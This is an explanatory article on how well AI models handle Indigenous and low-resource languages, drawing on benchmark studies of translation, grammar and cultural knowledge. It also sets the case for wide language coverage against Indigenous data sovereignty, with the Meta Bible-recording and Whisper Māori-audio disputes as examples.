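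Neither study included an Indigenous language, and the Bank's figures suggest that the number of speakers is a poor predictor of how well a model handles a language. Basque has far fewer speakers than Quechua, rich word formation and no known relatives, yet it scores nearly twice as high. Basque has about 60 times as much web text. Catalan presumably also benefits from its similarity to Spanish, since much of what a model learns from one carries over to the other. Quechua has no close relative among the large languages. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the scores either, since Nahuatl scores higher than Guaraní in the table with less text, but with 30 replies per language, a gap that small may be chance.

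*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) used existing dictionaries to test whether six open models could translate single words into and out of more than 2,700 languages. Each tenfold increase in the number of Wikipedia articles in a language came with a roughly similar gain in score, until the gains levelled off for the largest languages. The models also understood more words than they could produce. Asked for the Basque for "win", one model gave *ganar*, which is Spanish.

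ChiKhaPo can cover so many languages because it tests only single words. Some of its dictionaries are unreliable, and it marks a correct synonym wrong if the dictionary lacks it. It also doesn't test whether a model can build words from their parts, which is most of what writing Yup'ik requires. Still, in the roughly 200 languages where the comparison was possible, word scores correlated strongly with the quality of whole-sentence translation (0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it), so a model that fails at single words is unlikely to translate sentences well.

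### What later training takes away

A pretrained model may be better at a small language than the assistant made from it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) compared models in 101 languages before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using pairs of sentences that differ in one ending, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

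A score of 65 per cent is only 15 points above that baseline, so a three-point drop removes a fifth of the model's skill. The last column below divides the drop by the model's initial points above the baseline, using the averages for the largest model in each of six families.

| Web text in the language | Languages | Before | After | Share of skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
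| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Under 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet calculated that TinyAya lost only 1.4 per cent of its skill, averaged over languages, while the much larger Gemma 4 lost 30.9 per cent. They could not tell why the losses differed. Putting a short line in the same language before each sentence raised scores a little, most of all for the languages with the least text.

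The bottom row doesn't represent Indigenous languages alone. It includes Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon, but also Gothic and Hittite, which nobody has spoken for centuries. The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs, and all the models were open ones with their reasoning switched off. Scores also depend on the testing method. The finished 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 57 per cent when the researchers asked it which sentence was correct, against 79 per cent when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences.

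### Newer models

Recent models do better than earlier ones, though there is little evidence on Indigenous languages specifically. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested over 50 models in 30 languages, including Cusco Quechua and Guaraní. Each model translated English sentences into a language and back, and other models judged how much of the meaning survived. Quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of the web (0.86), but the penalty for languages with little text shrank with successive model releases.

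Burkert and colleagues also had linguists write grammar questions and kept the ones that were hardest for models. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The most common mistake was accepting an incorrect sentence, so such a model would be a poor proofreader for a school textbook. The test included only languages with settled spelling and a recognised standard, and Quechua and Guaraní barely qualified. Tests like this exclude languages whose speakers still disagree about spelling, as many Indigenous communities do.

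*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) used a similar method and found wide gaps between models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 79.0 and 27.8. A known weakness of round-trip translation is that nobody checks the intermediate text, so a model may write broken Quechua and still recover the English from it.

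People read the output in a 2026 contest run by AmericasNLP, a workshop on the Indigenous languages of the Americas. The contest asked entrants to caption pictures of Indigenous cultures in Bribri, Guaraní, Yucatec Maya, Central Veracruz Nahuatl and Wixárika, partly because communities need teaching materials that are expensive to make. The organisers first ranked entries by chrF++, which counts how many short runs of letters and words a caption shares with one written by a person. *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026), one of the entries, explains that this suits languages with many word endings. A score based on whole words would give no credit for a long word with one wrong suffix.

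*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) calls the task largely unsolved. Eight teams submitted 27 systems, and people evaluated the best entries for each language. Their evaluations showed, as letter counts alone would not have, that the strongest systems wrote captions readers could understand but that lacked descriptive detail and, above all, cultural grounding.

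No scores in an Indigenous language seem to exist yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models of late 2026. The most likely place for the first ones to appear is M-GATE's public leaderboard, which its makers keep updating and which lists each language separately. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a plan to test the slightly older GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia, but has no results so far. It is not known whether today's models still answer one request in three in the wrong language.

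### Fluent Igbo without the knowledge

Bui and colleagues' contest suggests a problem that better grammar won't fix. In October 2026, Uzor and colleagues measured it directly in an Igbo study that separates fluency from cultural knowledge. They wrote 296 questions about kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette, and asked each one both as multiple choice with four options and as an open question requiring an explanation of two to four sentences. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and AfriqueQwen, which was trained on African data. An Igbo linguist then marked 1,415 of the written explanations, covering 59 questions.

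On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0 per cent of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best by far, at 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. No other model, including AfriqueQwen, explained more than 4.5 per cent correctly.

The wrong options help explain the gap. One proverb teaches that people share resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear one. One of its wrong options describes dividing everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Even without any knowledge of Igbo life, a model can guess that a traditional proverb doesn't mean that. Llama 3.3 70B got 99.0 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right in English, so the English version barely tests the model.

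Multiple-choice scores can also hide gaps in cultural knowledge. Llama 3.3's score fell from 99.0 to 46.1 per cent when the questions were in Igbo, which suggests that the model knows the culture and lacks only the language. But in the written answers, even when question and answer were both in English, the linguist marked 93 per cent of explanations as mainly invention and 4 per cent as correct. Switching to Igbo made no significant difference to cultural accuracy for six of the eight models, while the quality of the language fell for five. Better translation would therefore have improved the Igbo without correcting the explanations.

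Gemini averaged 0.24 out of 2 for cultural accuracy in English and 0.78 in Igbo. It may have learned things from Igbo text that it doesn't use in English.

The weakest part of the study is the marking. Only one linguist marked the answers, and a more lenient marker might have passed many more explanations, though probably not enough to close a gap of 85 points. The linguist also gave accuracy and richness the same mark on every answer, so the two measures amount to one. Uzor and colleagues defend this by arguing that detail built on a false premise isn't richness. The models are also old by now, and the newest of the well-known ones dates from 2025.

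Gemini also marked the other models' answers. Its marks agreed closely with the linguist's on language quality (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (under 0.12), where they were far too high. A developer who relied on automatic marking could therefore mistake fluent Igbo for culturally accurate Igbo.

### Tests that nobody fluent has checked

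Many tests in small languages are machine translations of English ones. Icelandic shows the effects of this under fairly good conditions, since Iceland has linguists, a state language programme and two public model leaderboards. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three linguists mark each item in samples from twelve Icelandic tests as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

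No valid items were found in the machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fewer than a tenth of the sampled items from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were valid. In two machine translations of the same American school science questions, 20 per cent and 55 per cent of items were valid. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items.

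Some tests of how well models handle Icelandic contain errors. One translation replaced foreign surnames with Icelandic ones and credited the discovery of pasteurisation to Louis Guðmundsson. One question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times. In Belebele, a reading test whose makers say that fluent experts translated it by hand, the correct answer to a question about countries was Turkey, but it was translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Another test makes ungrammatical sentences by deleting a word from grammatical ones, but some of the Icelandic sentences were still grammatical without the word. Its creators had checked the results only in Danish.

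Bad items can raise or lower a model's score. A question that makes no sense lowers a strong model's score towards chance. The science test includes a question about why Nevada gets so little rain, which rewards what a model learned in English about the United States, regardless of how good its Icelandic is. The linguists knew which tests were machine translations, and they often disagreed with one another on three of the tests. They did not check whether removing the bad items would change how models rank.

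Shortcuts such as using model-written questions are more tempting for Indigenous languages, and the mistakes are harder to catch. MultiWikiQA consists of questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Fewer than half of the Icelandic questions passed review, and many of the other 305 languages have far fewer linguists to check them.

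## The case for covering more languages

Iceland has linguists to check its tests and a government that can approach an AI company directly. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) notes that the Icelandic government partnered with OpenAI to use GPT-4 in preserving the language, because it worried that Icelandic could not remain the default as daily life goes digital. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no government that could do this. People who want AI to cover as many languages as possible argue that developers should include those languages anyway, starting with whatever data exists.

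Supporters of covering more languages argue that people increasingly get information and services through software that reads, writes and talks. If the software can't handle a language, people stop using that language for those purposes, and the young stop first. Supporters also argue that training on larger languages can help a model handle small ones, so small languages need less data of their own than one might think. In their view, waiting for good data leaves these languages out in the meantime, and if developers publish what they build, speakers can improve it themselves.

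### What speakers stand to lose

Much of the evidence for the first steps of the argument is testimony. For *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta translation project, researchers interviewed 44 speakers of 36 low-resource languages. More than half feared that their languages would become endangered without sustained effort. A Tigrinya speaker said that language can bar people from education and work. Another interviewee recalled that during the Covid pandemic, older people in some communities relied on relatives who were better with technology for translated health advice.

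Speech tools matter most where people rarely write their language. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Omnilingual ASR* that without automatic transcription, nobody can search recorded folktales and political speeches. They also argue that younger speakers drift towards languages with working tools.

Covering more languages could also improve how models portray cultures. An Igbo speaker told the interviewers that better translation would let more people write about their culture in Igbo, and suggested Wikipedia as the place to do it. More articles by insiders would give models better material to learn from than outsiders' accounts. Meta contrasts Lingala, which has 45 million speakers and about 3,260 Wikipedia articles, with Swedish, which has 10 million speakers and over 2.5 million articles (many written by a bot).

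The interviews are weaker evidence that software can keep a language alive. Most of the interviewees were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology. They blamed the decline mainly on foreign media and the value of English for getting a job, and translation software changes neither. Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, lost its last native speaker in 1974. It now has thousands of speakers because of a revival movement that began before Google Translate added the language in 2024.

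### The main programmes

The organisations making this case have mostly built translators and speech recognisers, not assistants.

| Programme | Year | Task | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Language Left Behind (Meta) | 2022 | Translating text | 202 |
| Massively Multilingual Speech (Meta) | 2023 | Transcribing and speaking | 1,107 |
| Google Translate expansion | 2024 | Translating text | 110 added |
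| Omnilingual ASR (Meta) | 2025 | Transcribing speech | Over 1,600 |
| Omnilingual MT (Meta) | 2026 | Translating text | From 1,600, into about 1,200 |
| WAXAL (Google and African partners) | 2026 | Recordings for training speech tools | 27 |
| Latam-GPT (Chile's national AI centre) | Unveiled 2025 | General language model | Spanish, Portuguese and several Indigenous languages |

Developers need recordings with matching text to train a speech recogniser. For most languages, the only large supply is readings of the New Testament. Meta's *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* (2023) describes collecting an average of 32 hours of these readings per language, including for Tatuyo, an Amazonian language with a few hundred speakers. The company says it wants to encourage people to keep their languages alive by letting them use technology in their own language.

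Meta wanted ordinary speech for its later Omnilingual recogniser. Local organisations paid speakers of about 350 languages to talk about questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. One speaker started by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing in detail how the local birds nest.

In 2022, Google committed to building models for the 1,000 most spoken languages, a target that by itself would leave out most small peoples. Caswell (2024), in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, says that Google's additions to Translate include less widely spoken languages, among them those of small Indigenous communities and a few with almost no native speakers. Google has since broadened its aim from text translation to models that understand living languages as people express them, as Manyika (2026) describes in *AI for everyone in every language*.

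Latam-GPT is the only programme in the table building the kind of model that underlies an assistant. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it is free and open, that its training data includes Mapuche, Rapanui, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Quechua, and that the centre's general manager expects the work to take at least a decade.

An assistant could still use the other systems to transcribe a spoken question, translate it into English for the model to answer, and translate the answer back. Each step adds errors, and the model gives the same answer it would give an English speaker.

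### Borrowing from larger languages

What a model learns from one language can help it with others, as Spanish seems to help with Catalan. Caswell says this helped Google's model learn Awadhi and Marwadi, which are close to Hindi, and the French creoles of Mauritius and the Seychelles.

Keren and colleagues tested the effect on Upper Sorbian, with about nine hours of transcribed speech. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of letters someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. For example, a model that had never trained on German transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes". Correcting this takes six changes, and the correct text has 22 characters, so the error rate is 27 per cent.

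Researchers trained a small Sorbian speech recognition model from two starting points. One had been trained only on speech audio in many languages, and its error rate after further training was 7.2 per cent. The other had also been trained to transcribe over 1,600 languages, including Sorbian, and reached 2.9 per cent in a sixth as many training steps. With a model ten times larger, the audio-only starting point did better (1.8 per cent against 3.2), so prior transcription training seems to matter most for small models, which are also the ones a community could afford to run.

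Adding languages also does little harm to a model's performance on the others. When Meta expanded its 2023 speech model from 61 languages to 1,107, the error rate rose by about 0.4 per cent.

Borrowing from other languages helps a model read a small language more than write it. *No Language Left Behind* compared its 202-language translator with a much smaller one that handled only English, French and varieties of Arabic. The large model was better at translating every Arabic variety into English and French, partly because it was trained on more French. But the small one was better in 11 of 14 tests of translating from English and French into Arabic varieties. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale when they had models translate the Bible from English into 1,560 languages. Many models that could interpret a language produced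 nothing resembling it when asked to write it.

### Is a poor tool better than none?

Researchers often avoid small languages because the data is bad or because they fear doing harm. Keren and colleagues argue that not building for these languages "is itself a decision" and that researchers should deal with the risks by working with communities instead of withdrawing.

A language tool doesn't have to be perfect to be worth releasing, but it has to save its users some work. A Bhojpuri speaker told Meta's interviewers that correcting a machine translation took longer than translating by hand. Another speaker said she didn't need perfection, only something reasonably usable.

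Judging by the developers' own figures, many covered languages may not reach that point. Keren and colleagues use an error rate of 10 per cent as a rough quality threshold. This is lenient, since an 18-letter Yup'ik word would contain nearly two mistakes on average. Their largest model did well only in languages with more than ten hours of transcribed speech to train on.

| Transcribed speech in training | Languages tested | Error rate below 10% |
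|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

The kind of speech used for testing also matters. Most older collections contain people reading aloud in quiet rooms, often from scripture. For 13 languages that such collections already covered, adding the newly commissioned recordings to the training data cut the error rate on natural, often noisy speech from 39.5 per cent to 11.5 per cent. A community that tried the earlier kind of model on its elders' stories might have found it useless, even though its language was officially supported.

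Translation has a similar gap between coverage and quality. Omnilingual MT accepts 1,600 languages, but its developers count just over 400 that it understands "sufficiently well", which is still about twice as many as earlier systems. Alastruey and colleagues warn that at this scale a system can produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or unrelated to the target language. Google's translator has trouble with varieties of a language. Its Romani is closest to the Southern Vlax dialect but mixes in elements of other dialects.

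Even the language label on data can be wrong. When Meta had speakers check samples of its commissioned recordings in 206 languages, they found problems with the label for 20 of the languages.

The heavy use of scripture in training could skew how an assistant portrays a culture. Meta found that training on Bible readings did not make its 2023 speech recogniser write noticeably more religious language. Meta thought this was because the recogniser's method is much more constrained than a language model's. An assistant composes its own sentences, so it lacks that protection. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the text collections, which lean towards religious and formal writing, doesn't reliably make coverage fairer. Whether giving small languages more weight in training helps is a separate question.

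### What open release gives communities

*No Language Left Behind* published its models, a test set in 204 languages and scripts that rebuild its training data. Speakers can add a language to the Omnilingual speech recogniser themselves by supplying a few recordings with transcripts. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages excluded from its training. With ten examples, the error rate was 14.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the better of two models given no examples. Half of the 32 languages were well documented, so the error rate could be higher for a language with unusual sounds or unsettled spelling.

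Further training improves results but needs more equipment. Training even the smallest version on one language takes about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which is more than most language societies have. *No Language Left Behind* concedes that publishing a model doesn't give everyone equal access to it.

### The charge of extraction

Critics object that the aim of leaving no language behind can justify taking language data from people who would rather not give it. If every missing language is a gap to fill, a refusal looks like an obstacle. *No Language Left Behind* comes close to treating refusal this way. It expects to keep adding languages, and predicts that some communities will resist letting technology companies profit from their languages when those companies have few ties to them. It promises to build relationships with these communities and understand their needs, but does not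 promise to accept a refusal.

*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which outsiders treat a language as raw material and ask its speakers for intensive labelling work, often without proper credit, payment or any say over the resulting models. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare AI companies with the oil companies of the last century. What an AI company takes can be harder to see because, unlike an oil company, it appears to be giving something. They are writing mainly about governments that buy AI systems, but the point also applies to a free translator. Alastruey and colleagues say their translator could become the base for general language models, so text gathered to translate a language may end up serving other products.

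Keren and colleagues accept that the danger is real, but they reply that staying away also harms speakers, and that developers can avoid extraction by paying people, working through local partners and publishing the results. They admit that payment may pressure poor people to take part, and that governments or platforms could use transcription for surveillance or unwanted moderation. Research from outside the companies also supports partnership. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, interviewed community leaders, teachers and language activists, and concluded that involving speakers is vital to doing the work well and ethically.

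But payment covers only a small part of the model's training data. The commissioned recordings total roughly 3,500 hours, while the first stage of training used 4.3 million hours of speech. Some of the rest came from volunteers and funded partners, and some from a large internal collection. The fiercest disputes are over recordings that companies scrape from the web, where there is no partner to pay.

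WAXAL suggests that a company can fund this work without owning the result. African universities and organisations led the collection, and iAfrica reports that Google does not own the data. The project took three years to cover 27 languages. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* is sympathetic to community control but acknowledges that building trust and fair governance slows expansion. Supporters of broad coverage can fairly say that this delay harms speakers of languages not yet covered.

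Open release is the weakest part of the reply, because it gives everyone the same rights. Meta's 2023 speech models had a licence that ruled out commercial use, so neither other companies nor a community's own business could sell products built on them. The licence for the Omnilingual recordings allows any use, including commercial use, if the user gives credit. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents this as a way to empower language advocates. It does let them build what they like, but it lets every other company do the same, and the speakers can't withdraw that permission later.

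## The case for Indigenous authority over language and cultural data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves and their lands, languages and knowledge. Supporters of this right ask who decided that a model should learn more Quechua before they ask how it could. If a company pays speakers for recordings and then publishes them for anyone to use without the agreement of the communities concerned, the company has made that decision itself.

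Part of the argument is historical. Colonial states took land from Indigenous peoples and punished children for speaking their languages, which is one reason so little text in those languages exists today. Supporters fear that outsiders will also take the remaining text and recordings, now that they are worth money. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop where the technologist Amber Craig compared data collection with the surveying and taking of Māori land. Craig expects companies to sell the knowledge back to Māori in products that offer to explain their own genealogy to them.

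Outsiders also often can't tell what they have collected. A recording that sounds like an ordinary story may belong to one family or be meant for one season of the year, and only people who know the rules can say so.

Supporters of data sovereignty may also support the technology. Peter-Lucas Jones runs Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech tools. In Context's 2023 news report *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, he says such tools can help revive Indigenous languages, but that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

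Indigenous authority over data doesn't guarantee an accurate portrayal, since a people could approve a model that then portrays them badly. But supporters of data sovereignty would object even to an accurate portrayal if a company made it without permission, because they hold that the decision belonged to the people portrayed.

### What CARE adds to FAIR

Scientists who want to share data widely follow the FAIR principles, published in 2016. Data should be findable (it has a permanent identifier and a description), accessible (there is a clear way to get it), interoperable (it works with other data) and reusable. FAIR data need not be open to everyone. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that FAIR only requires clear conditions of access.

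A recording of a funeral song that a collector made without permission in 1910 could meet all four FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) objects that FAIR deals with the properties of data and ignores power and history. CARE is meant to complement FAIR with four principles about people and purposes.

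Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from their data, through their own innovation, better public services and a fair share of any value created. Speech recognition provided free to Sámi schools might count, but a product that only the company could sell probably wouldn't.

Authority to control includes the right to consent to the collection and use of data, which the people hold collectively as well as individually. It also covers how data represents and identifies them, so Sámi institutions would have a say in how the assistant describes the Sámi as well as in who uses the recordings. It also gives the people a right to see relevant data that others hold.

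Whoever uses the data is responsible for how it is used, so a company using Sámi data would have to publish evidence of how its use benefits the Sámi, help train Sámi data specialists and pay for new data grounded in Sámi languages and experience.

The Ethics principle requires putting the people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage and letting them judge the harms and benefits. The company would have to plan for later uses and record the data's origin, purpose and limits. CARE also rejects data that portrays a people in terms of what they lack. If applied too literally, this rule could exclude accurate figures on language loss, which Sámi institutions themselves need when they ask for school funding.

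### OCAP, Māori data sovereignty and consent

CARE is a minimum, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) asks data users to put a people's own standards first where these exist. Canada's First Nations, for example, have OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which is older than CARE and helped shape it. Ownership means a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal details. Control covers every stage of a project, and access means the Nation can obtain information about itself wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which matters because whoever has the files can copy them, whatever an agreement says.

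Māori data sovereignty is the principle that data about Māori people, culture or environments should be subject to Māori law and governance. Brown and colleagues explain that Māori regard such data as a *taonga*, a treasured possession that needs active protection. Authority may lie with a tribe (*iwi*), a sub-tribe (*hapū*) or another Māori collective, so a national Māori body can't necessarily consent for all Māori. Craig describes information as something to look after rather than own, which differs in emphasis from OCAP.

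Free, prior and informed consent comes from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It means that the people agree without pressure, are asked before the work starts, and know what they are agreeing to. The Declaration is not a treaty, and it mainly addresses states. The CARE Principles interpret its protection of cultural heritage as covering data. Informed consent is hard to get when a developer plans to publish a model openly, because the developer can't know how others will use it.

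None of these standards gives instructions for training a language model. The table applies their general terms to that case.

| | Collection | Training | Release | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Agree the purpose with the people and record the data's origin | Keep to that purpose and publish how the data is used | Show what the people gain | Review data collected earlier |
| OCAP | The First Nation decides what anyone may record | The Nation approves each use and holds the files | The Nation decides who gets the model | The Nation takes its files back |
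| Māori data sovereignty | The right tribe or sub-tribe decides, by its own protocols | Māori share in decisions throughout | Labels state Māori interests and conditions of use | The data goes home, or the holder destroys it |
| Free, prior and informed consent | Ask before recording or scraping, and accept a no | Ask again if the purpose changes | Ask again before publishing | Stop when consent ends |

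The requirements for training are furthest from current practice. A developer that scrapes the web rarely knows which pages come from which people, so it doesn't know whom to ask. Brown and colleagues describe the same problem in New Zealand's universities, which have no internal way to track the Māori research data they hold. Māori can't govern data that nobody can find, so a developer would have to start by keeping better records of its sources.

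Most of these standards also lack legal force. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them, and that companies have no legal duty to pay communities or share the data. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) calls for regulators to make CARE and OCAP binding on every AI system that uses Indigenous data.

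### Why copyright and personal consent fit badly

Copyright protects a particular text or recording, usually belongs to whoever made it, and expires. A linguist who records an elder's story may therefore own the recording, and the elder's people may have no rights to it. Copyright does not cover the knowledge in the story. Once the copyright on a song expires, anyone may use it, even if its singers still restrict it to certain people.

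Personal consent has a similar gap. A singer can agree to the use of her own voice, but she may have no right to give away her clan's songs. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) adds that some communities regard a language and all its uses as something they own, while others see it as belonging to the land. Owning a language would give far more power than copyright, since the owner could in principle stop a poet from writing in it. CARE and OCAP don't go that far, because they govern data.

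*Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) describes how Masakhane, a grassroots African project, trained translation models on text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, which supplied about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages. In 2023 Masakhane received legal advice that this breached copyright. It asked for permission and the Witnesses refused. Copyright allowed a church based in the United States to stop African developers from using text in African languages, and the speakers of those languages had no say in the decision.

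Other publishers already have and use the right of refusal that Indigenous peoples are asking for. API.Bible's *What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?* explains that the service, which supplies Bible texts to software developers, restricts AI training even on translations with Creative Commons licences.

### Meta and the New Testament recordings

Meta's 2023 speech project produced synthetic voices as well as transcription. Its New Testament readings came from Faith Comes By Hearing, a Christian charity in New Mexico, and from two other Bible sites, according to *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra et al., 2024). The researchers matched the audio to the text and trained a separate voice model for each language. Almost every recording has a single reader, usually a man, and where a language had several recordings they chose one. Having a single reader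 suits speech synthesis, but it also means each model presumably sounds like one real person.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (June 2026) objects that Meta scraped recordings in four Indigenous languages of Canada, apparently against the charity's terms, and released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, which the government of British Columbia set up to support First Nations languages and culture, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit, wrote the paper with Aidan Pine of the National Research Council of Canada.

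Faith Comes By Hearing's *API License Agreement* (2021) partly supports the complaint about terms. It lets approved developers build apps that give people free access to the Bible, prohibits most downloading, and requires every use to fit the charity's faith and mission. It does not list training speech models as a permitted use. But the agreement covers developers who get the recordings through the charity's API, so it wouldn't settle the complaint if Meta obtained them another way.

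These terms protect the charity and the publishers who license texts to it. If the charity had said yes, Meta would have had a stronger legal position, but most of the Council's complaint would still stand, because nobody had asked the readers or their communities.

Pratap and colleagues defend the project as a way to widen access. Like other supporters of wide coverage, they argue that a lack of speech tools may contribute to language loss. Meta's *Preserving the World's Language Diversity Through AI* (2023) describes the recordings as publicly available. The researchers also consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. This consultation addressed possible offence to Christians, but not whether the peoples who speak these languages would agree to the project.

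It is less clear how far Meta consulted speakers. According to the Council and the Endangered Languages Project, Pratap and colleagues reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers, but the section they cite doesn't exist in the published article. The article says that when the researchers checked for religious bias, they consulted a few native speakers, including speakers of Mongolian and Persian, but couldn't find speakers of most of the languages. The people who rated how natural the voices sounded didn't have to know the language unless it was English. Meta may therefore have released many of the voices without any speaker of the language listening to them.

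Communities may also care that the source is religious. Hutchinson notes that Bible translations often served to win converts, and cites research arguing that successful evangelism displaces or transforms traditional beliefs. A people that lost its ceremonies to missionaries may not want its first synthetic voice to come from a missionary recording, though Indigenous Christians may not object. Hutchinson examined 88 language-technology papers that mention the Bible, and 48 per cent of them dealt with at least one Indigenous language.

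### Whisper and the Māori audio

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech and translates it into English. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Members of Te Hiku Media's Papa Reo project objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it access (quoted in Willison, 2023), and who gave it the right to build something from that data and release the result openly.

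OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment, so its side comes mainly from its technical paper. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) present more data for rare languages as the way to improve results. Whisper's largest version scored 10.2 for Māori speech and 31.4 for Norwegian on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. OpenAI sees a low score as a reason to collect more Māori audio, but Papa Reo sees collecting more in the same way as repeating the offence.

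A later discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Māori language governance & removal*, shows how little anyone could do after Whisper's release. A user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how developers may use their data, and retraining Whisper without the Māori audio. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because no one else had the training data.

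Gandhi instead suggested suppressing Whisper's Māori label. Whisper predicts a language label before transcribing, and a developer can set the probability of the Māori label to zero so that the model never chooses it. But the model keeps what it learned from the audio, and anyone who downloads a copy can leave the setting out. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media replied that Māori wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI got it, and that they weren't asking for access to it.

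### Ten questions for companies

The June 2026 paper advises communities not to rush into partnerships and to decide what they want the technology for. It recommends publishing terms of use, protecting online data against scraping, and considering whether to restrict public access to some or all of that data. It warns that companies often demonstrate AI in English, although, as far as its authors know, almost no AI technology can reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language. Exaggerated promises can draw money away from the slow community work that keeps a language in use.

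The paper also raises environmental objections. It cites hydroelectric dams in Quebec, where much of Canada's AI computing takes place, and warns that rising demand for electricity can lead to Indigenous people losing their land. Consent to supply data would not resolve this objection, since the people who live near a dam may not speak the language in the model.

The paper ends with ten sets of questions for technology companies, in brief:

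1. What is the technology for, and how do you get consent before building and publishing it?
2. Where did the training data come from, and did both the copyright holders and the communities agree?
3. What are your policies on finding data and on developing and publishing Indigenous language models?
4. How do your policies match OCAP, CARE and FAIR?
5. How do communities take part, and does the relationship last beyond one project?
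6. Do qualified speakers check the model before release, and how do you know they have authority to share or verify their community's information?
7. Who weighs the risks against the benefits, and how much do the communities' views count?
8. How do you keep poor models from being released, and what do you do when a community objects?
9. Do you pay communities adequately and share the benefits fairly?
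10. What have you done for Indigenous languages so far, and why do you want to build this?

A company that had worked with one community could answer most of these questions from its contracts and records, but one that trained a general assistant on scraped text probably couldn't answer the question about sources.

The paper also proposes that companies let community collaborators own the data and the models entirely. That is feasible for a speech recogniser built for one language but not for an assistant, because training stores what the model learns from every language in the same parameters, and the Māori part can't be separated out. A people could still control the training data it supplies and set conditions on services that companies build in its language.

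### The right to refuse, and who holds it

Consent means little unless a people can refuse. They might refuse everything, or allow transcription but not synthetic voices, especially those of people who have died. Te Hiku Media has already turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, and Running Wolf says many communities will not work with a handful of large corporations.

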